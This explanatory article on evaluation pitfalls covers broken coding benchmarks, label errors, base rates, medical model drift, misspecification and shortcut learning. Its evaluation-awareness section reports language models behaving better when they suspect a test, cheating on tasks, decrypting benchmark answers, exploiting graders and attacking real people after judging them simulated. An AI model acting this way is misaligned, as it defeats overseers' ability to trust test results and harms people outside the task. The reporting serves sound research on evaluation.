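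The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, which a faulty test can cause. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of them were impossible, the highest score a model could get would be about 84%, roughly three points above the best published score of 80.9%.

Some models passed tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

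That is a sign of contamination, so OpenAI looked for more of it. It had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because when a test requires a name that nobody could infer, a model that has memorized it has a large advantage over one that merely programs well.

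### What a pass rate of 80.3% means

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

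If 70% of tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% says surprisingly little about a model's skill. Let s be its pass rate on the sound tasks and b its pass rate on the broken ones:

0.7s + 0.3b = 0.803

If the model passed every broken task (b = 1), it solved 0.503 / 0.7, or 72%, of the sound ones (s). If it solved every sound task (s = 1), it passed 34% of the broken ones. Its real success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere between 72% and 100%.

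If the broken tasks were all impossible, the highest possible score would be 70%. The model scored higher than that, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One explanation is *low-coverage tests*, which check too little. For example, a task might be to make a program accept dates written either as 5/12/2026 or as 2026-12-05, while the hidden tests include only the first form. A model that handles only that form passes with half the work undone. Low-coverage tests therefore make a model look better than it is, which is the opposite of what overly strict tests do.

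Low-coverage tests cannot explain all of the passes, however. The engineers judged 65.9% of tasks sound and named low coverage as the main flaw in another 9.4%, so a model that solved every sound task and passed every low-coverage one would score 75.3%. By the agents' count, it would score 76.7% (72.6% + 4.1%). To reach 80.3%, the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or copied the project's usual style. It may also have memorized the fix, though OpenAI's earlier audit found less contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

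Broken tasks also make comparisons between models less reliable. If one model scores five points higher than another overall, the entire gap could come from a 17-point difference on the broken tasks, with the two models performing equally well on the sound ones.

OpenAI uses coding scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A score that is too low could hide a dangerous capability, while one that is too high could lead a company to trust the model with work that it leaves half finished.

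### Mistakes in the answer key

Most tests outside programming rely on an answer key, and people make mistakes when they write one. Say a fraction e of the keys to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong, and a model answers a fraction p correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

On a test with two choices per question, a wrong answer is scored as correct when the key is also wrong. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, provided its errors are independent of the key's, and a perfect model scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must be reproducing some of the mistakes in the key.

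Wrong labels do more damage when one class is rare. In a test set of 10,000 computer files, 100 might be malicious. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless files as malicious, 199 files will carry that label, and about half of them will be harmless. A perfect detector would then appear to miss about half of the malware.

Many malware researchers take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts from antivirus programs. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that these verdicts are not always consistent. They warn against dropping the disputed files from the test, because the files that remain are the easy ones.

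In about 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, a language model marks at least some of the answers. The marking model's mistakes may follow a pattern. For example, if it gives long answers extra marks, models that tend to write long answers will score too high.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, a good-looking metric can describe a useless system. Suppose a company's detector catches 99% of attacks on its network and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless events. One event in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million events:

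| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Security staff who investigate them all will waste 99% of their effort and will probably start to ignore the alarms. The *base rate fallacy* is the mistake of overlooking how rare something is when trying to detect it.

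In symbols, with base rate π, sensitivity s (the share of attacks caught) and false positive rate f, the precision is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching every attack would hardly help, since raising s from 0.99 to 1 moves the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. The precision depends much more on the false positive rate, f, which would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real.

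A developer may never notice the problem in the lab. This detector has an AUC of about 0.99, and its measured precision is also 99% if the test set contains as many attacks as harmless events, which is a convenient way to include enough attacks.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

The base rate fallacy is one of ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues looked for in published research on machine learning for computer security.

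| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | The model gets information that it would lack in use |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on cues unrelated to the task |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers don't compare the model with good alternatives |
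| Inappropriate performance measures | The metric ignores practical needs, such as few false alarms |
| Base rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are when they interpret a result |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discusses how the system would do outside the lab |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

They chose 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper and then discussed it in front of a third, giving the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% and data snooping in 73%. More than half the papers had unsuitable performance measures, lab-only evaluations or unsuitable threat models. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

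Arp and colleagues picked the papers to cover a range of topics, not at random, so the 90% is not an estimate for the whole field. The reviewers' judgements seem solid. Their agreement was good even before they discussed their differences, and the 49 authors who answered a survey accepted 63% of the findings on average. About 77% of these authors thought the base rate fallacy was common in security papers, although the reviewers found it clearly present in only 10% of the sample.

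An experiment with Android apps shows how an unsuitable metric can hide a sampling problem. Arp and colleagues trained detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. The share of malware caught by DREBIN, a well-known method, fell from 96% to 85%, because the model had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps in the test were harmless.

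### The Epic sepsis model

Evaluating models only in the lab is a problem in medicine too. Epic, which makes medical records software for many American hospitals, also supplied them with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a large independent test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in this test was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

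The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order usually means that the doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it can score well without telling the doctor anything new.

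Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan to measure how much the timing of predictions affects the Epic model's score. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common first step when sepsis is suspected. The 0.87 includes predictions made when staff may already have been treating the sepsis, so the 0.53 comes closest to measuring the model's value as an early warning.

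Training a model on local patients can fix a mismatch between hospitals, but the model's score will be misleading if it counts warnings given too late. A hospital that installs a newer version still has to check how well the model performs on warnings given before treatment starts.

### Models that suspect a test

A sepsis model processes a test record exactly as it would a real one. The latest language models, however, often detect signs that a situation is artificial, and some then act differently. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* to mean that a model's text or internal activity represents the situation as a test, without implying that the model is conscious.

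In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a report on its safety tests. The company used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, as cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. Reading only what a model writes would miss some of these cases, because models do not always put such awareness into words, as Anthropic noted about the earlier Mythos 5.

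cheema's main complaint is that the report gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. Without that, a low rate of misbehaviour in the audit is hard to interpret. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, and suspicion shaped its choices in 43%, all of which went well. If those 43% would otherwise have gone like the rest, the rate without suspicion is 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. But the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting ones. If the model would have misbehaved in every one of them, the rate is 44%.

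Some experiments suggest that models look better than they are when they suspect they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This isn't conclusive, because suppressing such patterns might also disturb the model in other ways.

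peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the prompt instead. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a task designed to tempt it to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice spent only a couple of days on this, with a single type of task, and calls the results tentative. They are still worrying, because Fable 5.2 had also cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across a whole set of such tasks, yet seemed about as prone to lying and exploiting weak graders elsewhere.

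*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. Six models were compared in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for the better if the stated purpose was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

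This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, a tester needs to find out what the model infers the test is about, which is harder than finding out whether it infers that it is being tested. The direction of the error can then differ between tests, so no single correction will turn test scores into forecasts.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.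 The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismissed such cases would have dismissed the behaviour that was later directed at real people.

BrowseComp tests a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its answers in those cases were correct, but it did not find them through the kind of search the benchmark is meant to measure.

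One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses real conversations with a recent model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how people would use a new one. Real conversations contain fewer of the signs that let a model recognize a test, and they reflect what users actually ask for. OpenAI acknowledges that, for privacy reasons, companies usually cannot share users' conversations with outside researchers, so the evidence least distorted by evaluation awareness is often available only to the company that built the model.

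## Models whose assumptions do not match the data

A model can fail on a clinic's next patients even if the clinic tested it with no leaks, correct labels and a sensible metric. Every model's formula builds in assumptions. A risk score that adds a fixed number of points per year of age, for example, assumes that a year matters as much at 30 as at 80. *Model misspecification* means that no setting of the model's adjustable numbers can match the true relation in the data.

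The simplest case is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose that y = x² and that the training inputs x lie evenly between 0 and 1. The line a + bx with the lowest mean squared error has

b = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

a = E[x²] − b × E[x] = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6

where E is an average, Var a variance and Cov a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The best line is therefore x − 1/6. It runs above the curve in the middle and below it at both ends. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, and it accounts for 94% of the variation in y.

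### What more data does for a wrong model

Most models learn by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the adjustable numbers that make the training data most probable. Minimising the average of the loss −ln(q) comes to the same thing. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what this procedure finds when the truth is not among the candidates. Others had already worked on parts of the answer. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Akaike had linked earlier findings by Huber to a measure called the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

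D = E[ ln( g(y|x) / f(y|x) ) ]

Here g is the true probability of outcome y for a case x, f is the probability the model assigns to that outcome, and the average is over real cases. If the true chance of rain is 50% and a forecaster says 80%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. The divergence is zero only when the forecast matches the true probability.

White showed that, under fairly mild conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution as the amount of data grows. This is because the average loss over all cases equals the divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model (the randomness in the outcomes). With enough data, the average loss on the training set approaches this average, so minimising one minimises the other.

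Suppose the measurements in the example scatter around the curve with normally distributed noise of variance σ². The divergence of a line is then its mean squared distance from the curve divided by 2σ², so maximum likelihood also gives x − 1/6. Extra measurements would determine the −1/6 more precisely, but the fitted model would still be a straight line.

The usual standard errors are also wrong for a misspecified model. The textbook formula for the variance of an estimate is A⁻¹/n, where A is the average curvature of the loss at the best fit. The correct one is

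A⁻¹BA⁻¹ / n

where B measures how much the gradient of the loss varies from case to case. Statisticians call this the *sandwich* formula. If the model is correct, A and B are equal and the sandwich reduces to the textbook version. For the line fitted to 100 noiseless points, the textbook standard error of the slope is 0.026 and the correct one is 0.032, so a nominal 95% interval contains the best slope only about 88% of the time. There is no noise in y here. The slope varies because each sample contains different values of x, and the line tilts to suit them. Noise makes the discrepancy smaller. With a σ of 0.3, the textbook figure is less than 2% too low.

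The error can be larger in practice, and it can be in either direction. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 districts of Los Angeles. For the share of industrial buildings, the standard error rose from 0.32 to 0.59 under the sandwich formula, so an effect that had looked solid became compatible with chance. For median income, it fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The sandwich formula corrects only the error bars, which then describe the uncertainty about the best line, but that line may still be far from the curve.

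### Why the misfit can stay invisible

With a σ of 0.3, noise contributes 0.09 to the mean squared error and the misfit only 0.0056. The builders see a total of about 0.096 and cannot tell from it how much of the error a better model could remove. A narrow range of inputs makes the misfit even harder to see. Over an interval of width w, the best line's squared distance from the curve averages w⁴/180, so halving the range divides that average by 16.

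Suppose the inputs now lie between 1 and 2. The curve is the same, but the mean squared distance between it and the line x − 1/6 is 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times the earlier value. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. A held-out test with inputs between 0 and 1 cannot reveal this error, however many cases it contains.

A team that trained on inputs between 1 and 2 would find a different best line, 3x − 13/6, again with an error of 1/180. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that, in general, the best linear approximation to a curve depends on where the inputs fall. Two hospitals could each fit a line correctly, get slopes of 1 and 3, and conclude that x matters three times as much at one of them, although the relation between x and the outcome is the same at both.

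Builders can sometimes catch the problem by plotting the model's errors against x and looking for a curved pattern. White also proposed formal tests for misspecification. But checks that use only inputs below 1 cannot detect a bend that begins at 1.

### Shifts in inputs, base rates and relations

Distribution shift comes in several forms. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use the standard names for them:

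| Shift | What changes | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x), while P(y\|x) stays the same | Older patients start to arrive |
| Label shift | The base rate, P(y) | The disease becomes rarer |
| Concept drift | The relation itself, P(y\|x) | A vaccine lowers the risk for people with the same measurements |

A shift in inputs does no lasting harm to a model of the right form, because the relation it learned still holds. A straight line fitted to a curved relation fails after such a shift because it approximated the curve only near the original inputs. When the relation changes, even a model that fit the old data perfectly becomes wrong.

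A change in base rates is the easiest mismatch to correct, provided that ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. The builders multiply each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the disease falls from 10% of patients to 1%, a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 8%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same.

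Real shifts usually combine several types, some harder to notice than others. A clinic can see at once that its patients have become older, but it has to wait for diagnoses to tell whether their relation to patients' characteristics has changed.

### Reweighting the training data

If the new inputs differ from the training inputs, a natural remedy is to give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift*, analysed this method, now known as *importance weighting*. Each training case's loss counts w(x) times, with

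w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

where the two densities say how common the input x is in use and in training. Suppose that in use x still lies between 0 and 1 but high values are more common, with density 2x. A training case at 0.9 then counts 1.8 times and one at 0.1 counts 0.2 times. The best line becomes 1.2x − 0.3, and its mean squared error in use is 1/300 instead of the old line's 1/180.

Shimodaira showed that this weight is the best choice for a misspecified model when the sample is very large, and that equal weights are best for a correctly specified model. With a moderate sample, the best weights fall between the two, because weighting makes the estimates less stable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the result for correctly specified models by proving that, for a broad class of them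 and with enough data, no method beats ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

Having the right form helps a great deal, even far from the training data. Suppose the true curve is a parabola, and the model's builders fit a parabola to 1,000 points between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The fitted curve's mean squared distance from the true curve is about 0.0003 between 0 and 1, and 0.023 between 1 and 2. The error in the second range is about 85 times larger, but it keeps shrinking as the data grow, and it is already far below the straight line's error of 1.34 in that range.

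Importance weighting cannot improve the straight-line fit when all the new inputs lie between 1 and 2, because no training case lies in that range and every training case therefore gets a weight of zero. Having only a few relevant cases is not much better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training records come from a group that will make up 90% of the patients in use. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 90 and the others about 0.1. A common measure of how much information remains, (Σw)² / Σw², comes to about 12 records. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes weights from a learned summary of the inputs. This adds no new cases, but it reduces the instability that such uneven weights cause, and the paper gives a condition under which it lowers the expected error even for misspecified models.

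Weighting may also do little for large neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small study of image classifiers, found that weighting had an effect early in training but made little difference to final accuracy under covariate shift. The paper notes that its data may have been unsuitable for the question. Still, the result makes sense, because a network that fits every training case has almost no loss left on any of them, so weighting those losses differently changes very little.

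When a model is misspecified, the weight given to each group also determines who gets the worst predictions. Suppose 99% of patients have an x between 0 and 1, and the other 1% have an x between 1 and 2. The line that best fits all patients has an error of 0.007 for the majority and 1.05 for the minority. If the builders give the two groups equal total weight, the best line is 2x − 2/3 and the error is 0.089 for both. This greatly reduces the minority's error but raises the majority's about 13-fold. A parabola would fit both groups without this trade-off.

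### How deployed models age

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score, fitted to data from 2016, that estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same formula to more than five million veterans a year and followed their outcomes from 2017 to 2021. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The AUC and overall accuracy stayed stable.

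Most of that fall comes from the base rate, which dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score's error rates had stayed the same, precision would still have fallen to about 14.9%, which accounts for more than three of the four points. Part of the remainder arises because the score is a percentile and always flags a tenth of the veterans, so when fewer of them have a bad outcome, more of those flagged must be false alarms.

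Label shift is too simple an explanation for the drop, though. The average predicted risk was 3.7% at both the beginning and the end, so the inputs gave no sign of a healthier population. The drop came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people stayed away from hospitals. A veteran who was just as ill as before may not have been admitted, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Kolla and colleagues had found no significant drift before the pandemic, so a yearly rate of decay estimated from those years would have been badly wrong about what followed.

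Smaller studies suggest that a model's probabilities often become inaccurate before its ranking of patients does. A model is *calibrated* if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The *calibration slope* in the table should be 1. A slope of 0.71 means that when the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true odds ratio is about five.

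| System | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcomes after scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

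Calibration declined more when inputs were missing or arrived late than when the mix of patients changed. This is useful because a hospital can count missing lab results immediately, whereas some diagnoses take weeks. These findings are only correlations from four anonymous systems. Some of the apparent decline in systems A and B could also have occurred because staff responded to warnings and prevented the predicted outcomes.

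Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, show why calibration matters to a hospital. They trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on 455,496 later visits to the same Australian hospital. Its average AUC was slightly higher in the later years than in the original data (0.875 against 0.860). But the bed forecast that the hospital would have made by adding up the predicted probabilities was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. With about 208 visits a day, an error of 3.6 percentage points per patient, all in the same direction, is enough to cause this. Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The retrained models' forecasts still got worse over the years, possibly because each retraining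 used all the earlier data and so diluted recent changes.

Some models lose accuracy slowly, and the errors of others rise and fall over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 still had an AUC of 0.85 in 2018, against 0.88 for one trained on patients from 2017. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, the AUC of a score fixed in 2015 hardly changed, but the score predicted too many attempts in 2017, about the right number in 2021 and too many again in 2023.

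### What flexible models leave unsolved

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. This is largely true where training data are plentiful. A decision tree that keeps splitting can follow x² between 0 and 1 as closely as the data allow, which nearly eliminates the mean squared error of 1/180 left by the best straight line.

Outside the range of the training data, a more flexible model can make larger errors. For any x above 1, an ordinary tree predicts the value it learned at the upper edge, which is about 1. Its mean squared error between 1 and 2 is 2.53, almost twice that of the straight line, although any test on inputs below 1 would have favoured the tree. In safety-critical uses, the builders may not know which regions are missing from the data. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine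 learning* that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate is only an approximation.

A flexible model also can't make up for a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose that y = x² + z, where z is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the rest, and the model sees only x. The best prediction is x² + ½. If z later becomes 1 for everyone, every prediction is too low by ½, and it looks to the builders as if the relation between x and y has changed.

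Holzinger and Colletti found something similar with photographs from American high-school yearbooks. They trained networks to tell male from female pupils using portraits up to a given year, then tested them on later ones. The accuracy of the best image networks fell from about 93% to 79%, while that of a small, simple network fell only from 69% to 62%. The strong networks had relied on details tied to their period, such as hairstyles. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate model at training time is often the least robust, but on average the strong networks were still 17 points better on future portraits and lost their advantage only in the most distant years. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) warn in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is out of date, because the newer data may be harder. Training a fresh model on the new period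 helps to distinguish these two causes.

Making a model more flexible also doesn't remove the assumption that observations are independent. In the earlier example of a thousand scans from 50 patients, if errors on scans of the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, error bars that ignored this correlation would be about three times too narrow.

Finally, flexible models are prone to overconfidence. Once a model classifies a training case correctly, further training can still lower the loss −ln(q) by pushing q closer to 1, whether or not the evidence justifies that certainty. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model developed on 928 patients had an AUC of 0.88 on 152 later patients but a calibration slope of only 0.58, although neither the inputs nor the base rate had changed significantly. Builders can often correct this by fitting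 a new slope and intercept to recent cases, which takes far less data than retraining. This correction doesn't change the patients' ranking, so it would not change a percentile score like the one for veterans.

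## Models that learn shortcuts the test cannot detect

A flexible model can often fit the data equally well with many different parameter settings, only some of which are right. Training produces one of the settings that fit, and which one can depend on the random seed or another choice unrelated to the task.

Epidemic forecasts are a simple case. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows in proportion to

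e^((β − 1/D)t)

where t is the time in days, β is the number of people an infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, with cases doubling every three and a half days. At the peak, however, 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and 4.5% under the second.

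D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this epidemic model as an introductory example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They generated the data from the model's own equations, so the model was correctly specified, yet forecasts that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. More counts from the same weeks would hardly help, so epidemiologists bring in outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

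*Underspecification* means that many different models do equally well on the held-out test, so the test cannot show which of them will work well in practice.

### Same test score, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in large neural networks by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores and then ran *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check one behaviour.

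Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread, rather than the fall that all the copies shared, is evidence of underspecification. With 50,000 photos, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so some copies really were much better than others at recognising pixelated objects, and their accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict which. Copies of a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection varied less on pixelated photos (0.8 points) but still varied by 1.9 points on photos with reduced contrast.

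The language experiment used 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, which had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out test. The stress test used sentences about people with various jobs, in which the wording determines the answer and the pronoun's gender should not matter. Gender affected the results anyway, more in some copies than in others. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different *types* of model, so the random seed mattered about as much as the type of model. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the stereotyping (a correlation of 0.08). A team could therefore pick a less stereotyped copy with little or no loss of accuracy, but only if it ran the stress test.

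The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from a type of camera they had not trained on than on the standard test. The new camera's test had 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, and small samples vary more, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for sample size (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, they found signs of systematic variation in only one of the four skin types they checked (p = 0.03), a result that could easily be due to chance.

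### How a drain comes to stand for a collapsed lung

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The best-known medical example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken after the drain was inserted, and these are also labelled "pneumothorax".

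Training on such an archive favours detecting the drain over detecting the collapsed lung. With the loss −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, each image pushes the model's log-odds towards that answer with a strength of 1 − q. At the start, q is about 0.5 for every image. A drain is easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so learning to detect drains lowers the loss fastest. Once this has raised q to 0.95 for patients with drains, their images push with a strength of only 0.05, a tenth of the starting value, and no longer contribute much to learning what a collapsed lung looks like. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call this preference for easy cues *simplicity bias*.

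In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered the drain problem by having a radiologist review a model's mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% showed one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its precision was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

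An invented test set of 1,000 X-rays shows how an average can hide a model's use of a shortcut. Model A relies mostly on the drain, and model B only on the lung. The table gives the number of images each model gets right.

| Group | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 152 (95%) | 128 (80%) |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 12 (30%) | 32 (80%) |
| No collapse, drain | 40 | 16 (40%) | 37 (93%) |
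| No collapse, no drain | 760 | 741 (98%) | 699 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 921 (92.1%) | 896 (89.6%) |

Model A scores 2.5 points higher than Model B because drains and collapsed lungs occur together in the test set, as in the training set. Model B is ahead on *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, with 80% to A's 30%. The patients A misses are the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

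D'Amour and colleagues would call this a *structural* failure rather than underspecification, because using the shortcut raises the test score. If the lung alone were enough for a perfect score, a model that used the shortcut and one that didn't could both reach it, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. Developers can expose an arbitrary choice by training several copies of a model and comparing them, but this may not expose a structural shortcut, because every copy scores better by learning it.

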